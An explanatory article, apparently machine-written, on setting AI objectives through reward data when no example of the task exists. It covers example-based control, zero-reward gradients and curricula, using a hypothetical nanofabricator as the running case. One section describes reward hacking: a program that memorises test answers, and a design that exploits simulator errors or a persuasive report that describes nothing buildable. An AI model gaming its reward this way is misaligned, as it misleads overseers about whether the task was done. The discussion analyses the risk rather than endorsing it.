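# Setting an AI's objective by reward data when nobody has an example of the task

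## The problem: asking for a machine that nobody has built

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the system so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers use it to teach robots to handle objects and to make language models better at mathematics and programming. In nearly all of this work, somebody can recognise a good result, and usually somebody has already produced one.

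Suppose a developer wants an AI system to build a nanofabricator, a hypothetical machine that makes products by placing atoms or molecules in specified positions. Nobody has built one, so the developer has no working machine to show the system, and quite possibly no attempt that deserves a reward. This makes it unclear how to specify the goal at all. No single text seems to have started this line of argument. Robotics researchers developed part of it while looking for ways to tell a robot what to do without writing out a formula for success. Writers on AI risk developed another part by considering tasks too expensive or dangerous to allow a million failed attempts, often using nanotechnology as an example.

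### Objective, reward and policy

The basic terms are easiest to explain with a task that has plenty of examples, such as writing a short program that sorts a list of numbers. The objective is what the designers intend the system to bring about, in this case a program that sorts any list correctly. The policy is the system's rule for choosing what to do, expressed as probabilities over its possible actions or outputs. A language model's policy gives some probability to every program the model could write. The reward is the number that one attempt receives, such as the fraction of ten test lists that the program sorts correctly.

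Training acts on the reward and has no other access to the objective. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy produces program y, and r(y) for that program's reward. Training tries to raise the average reward

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y),

where the sum runs over all possible programs. The designers' intention enters this formula only through r. If r is a poor stand-in for what they meant, nothing else in the calculation corrects it.

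In one common scheme, the model writes a batch of programs, and training shifts probability towards those that scored above the batch's average. Suppose it writes eight programs, and two sort all ten lists while the other six sort only four. The average reward is 0.55, so the two good programs score 0.45 above it and the other six 0.15 below it. Training uses these differences to make the two more likely and the six less likely. If every program fails and scores zero, there are no differences for training to use.

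Researchers also speak of a reward landscape, which is reward as a function of behaviour, like height on a map. The landscape of the sorting task has slopes. For example, a program that fails only on empty lists might score 0.9, and a small repair raises that to 1.0. Training can climb where nearby behaviours earn different rewards, but it has no slope to follow if the landscape is flat except for one narrow peak.

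### Where the reward comes from

Somebody has to supply the information behind the reward. Reward data is the general name for it, and it comes in several forms.

| Form | What people supply | In the sorting task | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A record of someone doing the task | Programs by human programmers | Someone who can do it |
| Success examples | Finished results, with no record of how anyone reached them | Correctly sorted lists | At least one good result |
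| Scores | A number for each attempt | The share of test lists sorted | Attempts of differing quality, and a way to measure them |
| Comparisons | A choice of the better of two attempts | A programmer's pick between two programs | Two attempts, and a judge who can tell them apart |

Scores and comparisons look promising for a new machine because they do not strictly require that anyone has ever built one. But a judge who compares two designs for a nanofabricator today has only drawings to compare, and no one has confirmed how good either design is.

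Success examples require less from the user than demonstrations do. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) builds on the fact that a car detector detects cars because of its training pictures, while the formula that measures its errors might be the same for an aeroplane detector. The paper defines a robot's task by data in the same way. The user supplies a collection of states of the world in which the task is done, such as camera views of an open door, and writes no reward function.

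The aim of example-based control is to find a policy with the highest possible chance of reaching a solved state in the future, where a number γ between 0 and 1 gives later states less weight. Mathematically, this is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning in which the reward at each state is the probability that the state solves the task. But nobody knows that probability, and the user has only samples of solved states.

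The algorithm gets round this by training a classifier, C, to estimate from a state and an action whether success will follow. The ratio C/(1−C) represents the probability of future success. Training pushes C towards 1 on the success examples and towards γw/(1+γw) on ordinary moves from the robot's own experience, where w is the classifier's ratio at the next state. If γ is 0.9 and w is 0.5, the target is about 0.31. A state just before the open door therefore gets a high value, the state before that gets a slightly lower one, and the policy learns to choose actions for which C is high. Eysenbach and colleagues used this method to train an agent to pick up a hammer and knock a nail into a board, which none of the earlier methods they tried could do.

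Without success examples, the term that pulls C towards 1 drops out of the training formula. The remaining terms require the ratio at each state to equal γ times the expected ratio at the next state. Since γ is below 1, the only bounded solution is zero everywhere, which gives every action the same value and the policy no basis for choosing between them. The method removes the need for a reward function, but it still works only if somebody has seen the task done.

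That demand is easy to meet in robotics. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that users can find examples of success even for tasks they do not know how to solve. For instance, a person can use two arms to produce an example for a one-armed robot, or look for pictures on the internet. Neither method can supply an example of a nanofabricator, because nobody has built one.

In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) reduced the number of examples needed to five images per task. A robot could learn from five pictures, say, that the fork belongs to the right of the plate. They describe success examples as, in a sense, "the minimal piece of information needed to convey a task goal", because the pictures show what success looks like and leave the robot to work out how to reach it. Five pictures are enough because the classifier has already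 trained on many earlier tasks, such as other arrangements of objects, with successes and failures for each. Xie and colleagues say this training is unlikely to help if the new task shares no structure with the old ones.

### What a nanofabricator would be

Chemists ordinarily mix substances and let molecules collide at random until the right bonds form. A nanofabricator would instead hold a reactive fragment like a tool, press it against a workpiece at a chosen spot, and form a bond only there. By repeating this step under a program's control, it would build an object piece by piece to an exact plan. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, gave the idea its main technical treatment in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) cites the book for the underlying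 chemistry, mechanosynthesis, in which chemists direct the bond by positioning and orienting the reacting pieces in three dimensions rather than relying on heat, light or electrical excitation.

Scientists long disputed whether such chemistry could work at all, most famously Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 article in a cryonics newsletter, recalls that after that debate critics often dismissed proposals for molecular repair as chemically implausible. The newsletter isn't neutral, since cryonics depends on some such technology for its hopes of repairing frozen bodies, but the article usefully points out that Drexler never denied the need for many reactions, specialised tools and error correction. Even by its main advocate's account, then, a nanofabricator is a large system with many parts, and getting one reaction to work is still far from building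 the whole machine.

The name "nanofabricator" can mislead. ATLANT 3D, a manufacturing company, sells a machine called the Nanofabricator Pro. According to *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI*, it deposits extremely thin layers of material at chosen places, for research on chips, sensors and new materials, but it does not assemble products atom by atom.

### What existed by 2026

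Nature has one partial example, the ribosome, which is found in every living cell. It reads a genetic template and strings amino acids together into a protein. It is a molecular machine that follows a program, which is a good part of what Drexler had in mind. But it makes only protein chains, which then fold into shape. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) makes this comparison when describing the work of Cowie and colleagues, who try to build three-dimensional structures directly. It adds that the result is not yet a molecular assembler.

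That work, from the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies, is probably the closest any laboratory has come to Drexler's proposal. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a surface and maps individual atoms with a tiny electric current. The CBN researchers reversed this arrangement by putting a flat silicon chip on the moving side and scattering tall, three-legged molecules on the surface opposite. Each upright molecule is both a probe for imaging the chip and a tool that carries two carbon atoms to it.

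To place a carbon pair, the team strips two hydrogen atoms from the chip, leaving two reactive sites. It removes an iodine cap from the tool molecule to expose the carbon, lines up the tool and the target, and switches off the voltage. Then it brings the two together repeatedly, each time 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre) deeper, until a bond forms. When the chip draws back, the carbon stays on it.

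In this way Cowie and colleagues placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X, at four degrees above absolute zero. They also added carbon to carbon, building two four-atom chains side by side in four steps with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent. Multiplied together, these rates give about a 70 per cent chance of getting all eight atoms right without a repair. A larger product would need far more steps. A cube of diamond ten nanometres on a side, for example, holds some 176,000 atoms. Even if every step had a 97 per cent success rate, the chance of completing a thousand in a row without an error would be about six in a hundred trillion.

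A working machine would therefore need much better tools, or a way to notice and undo mistakes, and there is a little progress on both. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, a companion paper from the same company, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) changed one atom in the tool molecule from germanium to carbon and slightly shortened the molecule's legs. On bare silicon, the old tool had left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 tries. The new one removed a silicon atom in all 163 tries and never left any carbon. The team used it to cut an L-shaped pattern of about ten atoms and, in one case, to remove a stray atom that an earlier step had left on the surface. Blue and colleagues call such methods a prerequisite for eventual products, which seems fair. However, both papers are preprints, the company hopes to sell the technology, and it treats the data behind the companion paper as its intellectual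 property, so outsiders cannot yet easily check the figures.

Researchers in this field already use reinforcement learning, and their successes show what learning from reward requires. Leinen, Esders and colleagues (2020) used it to pull single molecules out of a larger structure in *Autonomous robotic nanofabrication with reinforcement learning*. In *Autonomous Single-Molecule Manipulation Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Ramsauer, Simpson and colleagues (2023) needed about 2,250 training iterations before their algorithm could control one molecule in the electric field of a microscope. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025) arranged carbon monoxide molecules into artificial structures in *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*. AZoNano covered the laboratory's system in September 2026 in *Scientists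 Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom*.

Techno-Science's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* reports that a system at Oak Ridge arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb, using about 900 operations over more than 25 hours. The system received a reward for each successful move and adjusted its electrical settings and speed accordingly. A move took about a minute, and the microscope could show where the molecule had ended up. The researchers then checked that electrons in the honeycomb behaved as they do in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. So the experiment had quick, repeatable attempts, visible results, a structure chosen by people and a real material to compare the product with. A project to build the first nanofabricator would have few of these advantages for the machine as a whole, though it might have some for single steps.

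### What examples supply

Examples of a task usually provide several things at once, some of which are easy to overlook. The most obvious is a signal to learn from. In the Oak Ridge run, this signal was about 900 successful and unsuccessful moves. Trying to build whole nanofabricators would not provide a similar stream of successes and failures, because early attempts would presumably all fail, and each might take months or years.

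Examples also define success. A few images of open doors show what "open" means more precisely than most people could say in words. The phrase "a machine that builds products by placing atoms in specified positions" is much less precise. Read loosely, it already covers the CBN microscope, since an X of 18 atoms could count as a product. Whoever specifies the goal must decide how large the products have to be, how many kinds the machine should make, how many misplaced atoms are acceptable and how much human help is allowed. If a working nanofabricator existed, it could serve as an example, and nobody would have to think of many of these questions in advance.

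Examples can also convey constraints that nobody wrote down. Human programmers' sorting programs finish in reasonable time and leave the user's other files alone, and a system that learns from a thousand of them will tend to do the same. People would want a nanofabricator to stop when told, release nothing poisonous and make only what they ordered. They would surely also want things that they would think of only after seeing a machine that lacked them. Even where examples exist, they are an imperfect guide. Eysenbach and colleagues describe a person who puts things away on a shelf at eye level, which may lead a robot to infer wrongly that high shelves are better than low ones. Examples from easier and safer tasks could supply some of the missing constraints, but it is much disputed whether what a system learns from them carries over to the hard task.

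Finally, developers use examples to test the result. They keep some out of training and see how the system does on those. Xie and colleagues did this with their goal classifier, scoring it on images it had not learned from. Without examples, developers have to infer whether the system succeeded. Cowie and colleagues faced this problem on a small scale with their four-atom chains. No one had reported that structure before, so they had no earlier image to compare with theirs. They had to combine several independent lines of argument, based on simulated images, energy calculations and the behaviour of the tool molecule. The identification looks sound, although one feature of the simulated image was missing from the real one, which the team attributed to the microscope's limited resolution.

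A project can have some of these things without the others. An unsolved problem in mathematics may have an exact definition of success (a valid proof) but still give no signal because every attempt fails. A simulator can give plenty of signal by scoring a million designs, although nobody has shown that a high score means a working machine.

### No machine, or something else that earns the reward

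Training a system towards a goal of this kind can go wrong in two ways. The system may fail to produce the machine, in which case the developers lose time and money but can see from the low rewards that it failed. Or the rewards may rise while the system produces something else. In the sorting task, this would be a program that recognises the ten test lists and prints stored answers, which earns a perfect reward but cannot sort any other list. For a nanofabricator, it might be a design that works only because of an error in the simulator, or a persuasive technical report that describes nothing anyone could build.

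*Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on AI risk, argues that failures of this second sort will become serious. It reasons that developers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language, so a system trained on them may do what the code specifies but not what the developers meant. The essay acknowledges that researchers who work on language models now commonly dismiss this worry, but replies that today's models are helpful because they imitate people, and that future systems will be shaped more by reinforcement learning. The strength of this reply depends on a forecast about how developers will train those systems.

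Xie and colleagues already had to guard against this mechanism in 2018, when they used a classifier to judge pictures of tableware and rope. The classifier sometimes took a failure for a success, and a robot that seeks high reward can end up in exactly those situations. They therefore gave reward only when the classifier's confidence passed a threshold, which they chose by checking it on other tasks with known answers. The sorting program can be checked in a similar way, on an eleventh list. The designers of a first nanofabricator could also set a threshold, but without a machine known to work, they could not check it.

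## Testing whether reward can teach the task at all

A developer can estimate before training whether a reward is likely to teach a system anything. The estimate depends mainly on the chance that one attempt by the current policy succeeds. If that chance is so low that every sampled attempt fails, the system learns nothing, however well the reward matches what the designers want.

### How a reward changes the policy

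A policy such as a language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training changes them so that the average reward, J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y), goes up. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The reward of a given output does not depend on the parameters, so

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y).

Nobody can add up this sum directly, because a language model has far too many possible outputs. But calculus gives ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), which leads to an equivalent formula:

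∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y).

This is an average over the policy's own outputs, so training can estimate it from a sample. It draws G attempts, scores them and computes

(1/G) Σ rᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ).

Each term in the sum is an attempt's reward times the parameter direction that makes that attempt more likely. A success has reward 1 and moves the policy towards repeating it, while a failure has reward 0 and adds nothing. If all G attempts fail, the sum is zero and the parameters don't change.

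Developers of language models often use a group-relative version of this update, known as GRPO. It replaces the reward rᵢ with an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/s,

where m is the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem and s is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. For the eight sorting programs described earlier, s is about 0.26, which gives the two good programs an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward c, then m equals c and every difference rᵢ − m is zero. (Software typically adds a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero.) The reward then contributes nothing to the update, whether the programs are all perfect or all useless.

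Without the subtraction, equal rewards above zero would still move the parameters, but only at random. The average of ∇log π(y) over the policy's outputs is Σ ∇π(y), the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always one.

Changing the objective does not help if the model never succeeds at the task. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising the logarithm of the success probability p instead of p itself. This multiplies the weight of each problem by 1/p, so a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries counts a hundred times as much as it would under p. The method averages ∇log π over only the successful attempts. It beat GRPO in all the paper's tests, but when no attempt succeeds there is nothing to average, so the update is still zero.

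### Estimating the success probability

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then G independent attempts all fail with probability (1−p)^G, so the chance of at least one success is 1−(1−p)^G.

| Success probability p | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 63% |
| One in a million | 0.0008% | 0.006% | 0.1% |

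The developer can estimate p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, by sampling the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) K times and counting the successes. Even if every attempt fails, the result puts an upper bound on p. The probability of K straight failures is (1−p)^K, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/K, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So p is at most about 3/K, with 95 per cent confidence. After a thousand straight failures, p is probably below 0.3 per cent.

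The developer can compare this bound with the number of attempts possible in the training run. After 10,000 failures in the test, for example, a run of 100,000 attempts would produce at most about 30 successes, and possibly none, if the success rate stayed at its initial level. The test can never show that p is zero, and a low bound requires many attempts, which is difficult for a machine that takes months to build. Thirty failed attempts to build a nanofabricator would show only that p was probably below 10 per cent.

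*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run started without such a test. It was Verma's first serious run, and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 training steps. The task was far beyond the base model, so every attempt in every group failed and the updates had no differences in reward to learn from. Before a run, Verma now checks that the model sometimes succeeds and that attempts at the same problem earn different rewards, and also decides when to give up.

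A high failure rate alone is not enough reason to stop a run. Verma nearly stopped another run, in which a 32-billion-parameter model was training on hard competition mathematics and 70 per cent of the steps showed zero reward. But the model was learning steadily from the steps where some attempts succeeded and others failed. These are one practitioner's experiences on a few processors, but the update formula predicts both outcomes.

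The test can also give a false zero. Verma's runs on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, began with a limit of 256 tokens (words or word fragments) per attempt, which cut off every attempt before it was finished. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the reward eventually reached 2.96 out of about 3. A developer who has one correct answer can catch many faults of this kind by running it through the scoring program. Nobody has a correct answer for a nanofabricator, so it would be hard to tell a broken scoring program from a task that is too difficult.

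A reward above zero does not always mean that the system is making progress on the task. Developers sometimes add a small reward for formatting an answer correctly, so that the model has something to learn from early on. Verma warns that the model may then earn the format reward every time while its answers remain wrong. The test should therefore count successes at the task itself.

### A design with forty choices

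Suppose a machine design consists of 40 choices with 10 options each, and exactly one combination works. A policy that chooses uniformly at random finds it with probability 10^−40. A much better policy, which picks the right option half the time for each choice, succeeds with probability 2^−40, so it would need about 1.1 trillion attempts on average to get its first success. At one attempt a minute, this would take about two million years.

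Finding the right choices takes far fewer trials if someone can check each one as the policy makes it. The policy tries options for the first choice until one passes, keeps it, and moves on to the second. With 40 choices and 10 options for each, even blind search needs at most 400 trials. The policy that is right half the time needs about 80 on average.

Small gains in reliability at each step also matter a great deal. A policy that chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time makes all 40 choices correctly in about 1.5 per cent of attempts. That is enough for ordinary reinforcement learning, because about one in nine groups of eight attempts would contain a success.

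Real designs may be easier to find because many different combinations may work. Even if 10^18 of the 10^40 combinations did, though, blind search would succeed only once in 10^22 attempts. Choices in a real design also interact, which makes the task harder. A bearing can look fine alone but jam once the designer has settled the shape of the part next to it. A step-by-step check therefore has to determine whether a partial design can still lead to a working machine, which is much harder than determining whether the latest part is well made. The CBN microscope could show whether a pair of carbon atoms had landed in the right place, but not whether a nanofabricator should have a pair there.

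### The barrier set by the base model

Two groups of theorists have worked out how far the example generalises. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a simplified language model that writes a response of N tokens, choosing each from k options. The model scores every option from a fixed set of features, and training changes only the weights on those features. They assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response, and that some set of weights would score each correct next token at least γ above every alternative when the earlier tokens are correct.

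Let α be the probability that the base model gives the correct response to a prompt. The reward is 1 for the whole correct response and 0 for anything else, which makes it an outcome reward. On such prompts, a version of the policy-gradient method can raise the probability to 1−ε. The number of attempts that someone has to score grows roughly as

(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²,

leaving out logarithmic factors. If α is one in a hundred, training is cheap. If α is ten times smaller, the part of the cost that depends on it is ten times larger.

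On the prompts that the base model handles worst, α may be as low as k^−N, the probability that a blind guess is right. To bring the average error well below the base model's, training has to improve on these prompts too, which may take a number of scored attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, for some problems, no method that learns from outcome rewards can do much better than their algorithm. A better way of pretraining doesn't help in general either. In the worst case, the base model needs so many worked examples to do better than blind guessing on the hard prompts that its error is already low without reinforcement learning.

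With process rewards, someone says after every token whether the response is correct so far. In the worst case, this reduces the k^N term to about N × k. For 40 choices with 10 options each, that is 400 instead of 10^40, as in the design example. The base model then needs a reasonable chance of getting the next token right after a correct beginning, rather than of getting the whole response right.

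Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also ran the simplified model on an artificial task with responses of 128 tokens. The task had 32 clusters of prompts, and for four of them the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10^−12. Training with outcome rewards for 4,000 steps, with 1,024 attempts per step, improved none of the four. Training with process rewards raised the average probability of a correct response on those four.

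It is less certain how much of this carries over to real systems. Real networks change their features as they learn, and practice on easy problems may help with hard ones in ways that a worst-case theorem does not capture. The theorems also assume a process reward that is never wrong. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. The trained model did better over much of the difficulty range, but neither model solved any of the hardest problems. This fits the theory, although they made only 64 attempts per problem. By the 3/K rule, 64 failures on one problem show only that p is probably below about 5 per cent.

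Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, reach a related result through the idea of coverage. Their coverage coefficient is

C = max π*(y)/π₀(y),

where π₀ is the base model and π* is the best policy that training could reach under a penalty for moving away from the base model. C is thus the largest factor by which training would have to multiply the probability of any response. Roughly speaking, it is also the number of responses someone must draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance. In the design example, with a base model that is right half the time at each step, C is about 1.1 trillion.

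Their theorem concerns algorithms that can find responses only by sampling from a model, again one with fixed features. Such an algorithm must either obtain rewards for a large share of all possible responses or draw a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to C, up to a ceiling that depends on the number of features and the strength of the penalty. The proof uses a case with one good response that the base model rarely produces. The algorithm can then search blindly through the possible settings of the model or keep sampling until the response appears.

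This is a limit on computing, and Foster and colleagues show that the number of rewards can stay small even when C is large. Their algorithm draws many responses from the base model but asks for a reward only when a pair of responses differs enough from those it has already scored. Using more computing to need fewer rewards would be useful for a laboratory, because proposing designs by computer is far cheaper than building them.

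Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu find no such saving, apparently because the two papers' assumptions differ on how much a failure reveals. Foster and colleagues assume that differences in reward follow a simple formula in the features, so the scores of mediocre responses help to predict the score of an excellent one that nobody has tried. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu give a reward of 1 for a single correct response and 0 for everything else, so a failed attempt reveals almost nothing. A developer who wants an AI to design a nanofabricator would therefore want to know whether partly working designs can earn different scores, and whether those scores help to find a design that works.

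### Can reinforcement learning exceed the base model?

The theorems concern simplified models, but researchers have also tested whether reinforcement learning gives real language models abilities that their base models lack. The best-known evidence for a limit comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They compared how models did on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

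The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, for instance, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90 per cent but lowers the second to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5 to 45 per cent. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

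A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had answered 25 of these correctly and had given at least one sound argument for 24. The trained model had also answered 25, with at least one sound argument for 23. Guessing does not seem to explain the pattern, which also appears in the programming results, where a lucky guess would have to pass a whole set of tests.

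Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. This is little help to someone who wants a first nanofabricator, because no stronger model has a solution to copy.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes that the limit is permanent. It argues that training on a suitable series of tasks can teach a model to solve problems that the base model did not solve even with many attempts. But it agrees that standard training has this limit because a problem with no correct attempt gives the model no successful reasoning to reinforce. Both sides therefore expect outcome rewards alone to fail on such a problem. They disagree about what training can do once it has the outside structure it needs, such as a series of tasks.

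Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied what training changes in a model. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of their four-billion-parameter base model on 120 competition problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Substituting these tokens, at about 4 per cent of positions, recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement. Only making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35 per cent.

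Training evidently did more than make the base model more decisive, and taught it something about which choices to make at certain points. Zhang and colleagues tried sampling in a way that favours responses the base model already considers likely, but this brought no consistent gain on the competition problems. Using the base model's own first choice at the points of disagreement raised the success rate to 14.7 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent when they used the trained model's choices. A few such choices can have large effects, since everything that follows depends on them. With the substitutions, the solutions were nearly twice as long.

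The hybrid also solved 67.5 per cent of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model. So at least some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed seems avoidable, although the hybrid has to run both models at every step.

These results favour the view that standard reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at using abilities it already has, but they do not establish a fixed ceiling. The experiments used open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and more interaction with an environment might produce different results. It is also unclear what counts as "beyond the base model", because a base model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. With enough attempts, it could in principle write almost anything, including the plans for a nanofabricator if text can express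 them. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and base their conclusion on practical numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. That standard also suits someone choosing a training method, because no training run will benefit from a success probability of 2^−40.

### How much pretraining contributes

Reinforcement learning works on language models at all because pretraining has already made good answers fairly likely. *Foom & Doom 2* illustrates this with "somewhat-made-up" odds. When asked for a difficult mathematical proof, a model with random parameters might answer correctly with probability 10^−50. Pretraining on text might raise that to 0.1 per cent, then training on human or AI feedback to 1 per cent, and then reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers to 30 per cent.

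Bits make these improvements comparable. One bit is a doubling of the probability, so a rise from p to q is worth log₂(q/p) bits.

| Stage | Success probability | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10^−50 to 0.1% | 156.1 |
| Human or AI feedback | 0.1% to 1% | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with checked answers | 1% to 30% | 4.9 |

On these figures, pretraining supplies about 95 per cent of the 164 bits. The essay puts the share at 99 per cent, but its argument does not depend on the exact figure. The starting probability is so small that pretraining supplies most of the bits under almost any plausible guess. The essay also says that this may change if developers greatly expand reinforcement learning.

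The share of bits understates how much the later stages matter to a user, who would notice the rise in success rate from 0.1 to 30 per cent more than any earlier improvement. But reinforcement learning could not have started at a success rate of 10^−50. It can start at 0.1 per cent, where a thousand attempts have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one success.

The same arithmetic applies to the machine with 40 choices. Going from blind search to certainty takes about 133 bits. A policy that is right half the time at each step already has 93 of them, but the remaining 40 are still too many for outcome rewards to supply to a policy that has never succeeded. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for a real nanofabricator. Pretraining text includes much chemistry, the literature on mechanosynthesis and reports of single reactions that worked, so a model might do well on parts of the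 design. But the text includes no account of a complete machine that worked, and even a model that knew every part fairly well could have a negligible chance of getting them all right at once.

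## Building a series of easier tasks that leads to the hard one

When a model never succeeds at a task, a developer can first train it on easier tasks that it sometimes completes. This practice may raise its chance of success on the hard task until a few attempts succeed, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then be used on the hard task itself. Researchers call such a series of tasks a curriculum. Choosing the easier tasks is difficult because some teach the model nothing it can use later.

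### Finding the way through a star

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies this with a puzzle whose difficulty can be set exactly. A star graph has a central node with several branches. The model receives a jumbled list of connected pairs of nodes and must write out the path from the centre to the tip of one branch. For example, if the list includes 81–252 and 97–81, the path from 97 to 252 is 97, 81, 252. The degree of the graph is its number of branches, and the path length is the number of nodes on each path, counting the centre.

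The hard version of Prakash and Buvanesh's task had degree 10 and path length 10, which makes 90 pairs to search. An attempt earned a reward of 1 for the exact path and 0 for anything else. The base model, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters, never found the exact path. Prakash and Buvanesh deliberately gave it no worked solutions and tried four training methods.

One of the four methods was a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the spread. It failed, as expected from its update formula, which gives no learning signal when every attempt scores zero. Other researchers had designed the remaining three to learn more from scarce rewards.

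VinePPO tries to work out which steps of an attempt helped. After each step, the model finishes the attempt three times from that point, and the average reward of these continuations is the value V of the point. The advantage of step i is

Aᵢ = V(after step i) − V(before step i).

If a step raises the chance of success from one third to two thirds, its advantage is one third. But if no continuation ever succeeds, V is zero everywhere and so is every advantage. The step scores all come from the final reward, so they contain no information when the final reward is always zero. (The process rewards in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theorems are different, because there somebody judges each step independently.)

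In Progress Rewards, a second model, called the prover, finishes the attempts. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers that could solve about 65 and 85 per cent of the hard graphs. With these provers, about 50 and 60 per cent of steps had non-zero advantages, but the model still failed and often filled its answers with repeated characters or words. They suspect that the provers worked too differently from the model being trained. A step that helps a prover may be useless to a model that cannot continue from it.

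The last method, best-of-N fine-tuning, rewards the model for getting at least one of N answers right, which should encourage varied attempts. It does change the model when every attempt fails, but only by making those attempts less likely. With a weak penalty for moving away from the base model, the answers degenerated into repeated characters. A stronger penalty at the start kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

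Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of two of these methods, so programming errors could have caused the failures. To check, they tested all four methods on graphs of degree 3 and path length 3, which the base model solved about 20 per cent of the time, and all four learned the task. They also trained VinePPO and Progress Rewards about five times as long on the hard graphs, but this didn't help.

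### Why the choice of easy task decides the result

Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to the ordinary method and changed only the training problems.

| Training graphs, in equal shares | Result on graphs of degree 10, length 10 |
|---|---|
| Degree 10, length 10 only | No success |
| The same, plus degree 2, length 5 | No success |
| The same, plus degree 5, length 2 | No success |
| The same, plus degree 5, length 5 | About 85% solved |
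| All four kinds | Learned the hard task |
| Degree 5, length 5 only | About 65% solved |

The model's written reasoning suggests why two of the easy tasks failed. With only two branches, the model learned to look at two and then answer, which always works on a graph of degree 2 but usually fails on one of degree 10. With a path length of 2, the destination is next to the centre, so the model only had to find one pair in the list. It never needed to follow a branch to its end, go back and try another.

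Graphs of degree 5 and length 5 require both skills. The model has to follow a branch through several nodes without inventing any, then return and work through the other branches. A model that can do this on five branches needs no new skill to do it on ten, which probably explains the last row of the table, where the model solved about 65 per cent of the hard graphs without training on any.

An easy task is therefore useful if the easiest way to solve it also works on the hard task. A task's difficulty alone doesn't determine whether this is true. In both failed mixtures, the average training reward rose to about 0.5 and stayed there because the model solved all the easy graphs and none of the hard ones. A developer who watched only the average might have mistaken this for progress.

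Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in every easier version available, since it is hard to know in advance which one will help. This worked in their experiment, where the useful graphs made up a quarter of the mixture. The approach still requires at least one of the available tasks to be useful. They tested only one small model on one puzzle, and they leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or programming.

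### Partial credit and then full marks

Sometimes a developer can keep the hard task and make its reward easier to earn. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried this with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a computer game in which the player designs factories to sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured squares, and the factory must accept some tapes and reject others. It can only remove a colour from the front of a tape, add one to the back, or send the robot along different routes. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for these factories, so no model could have seen solutions in it during pretraining.

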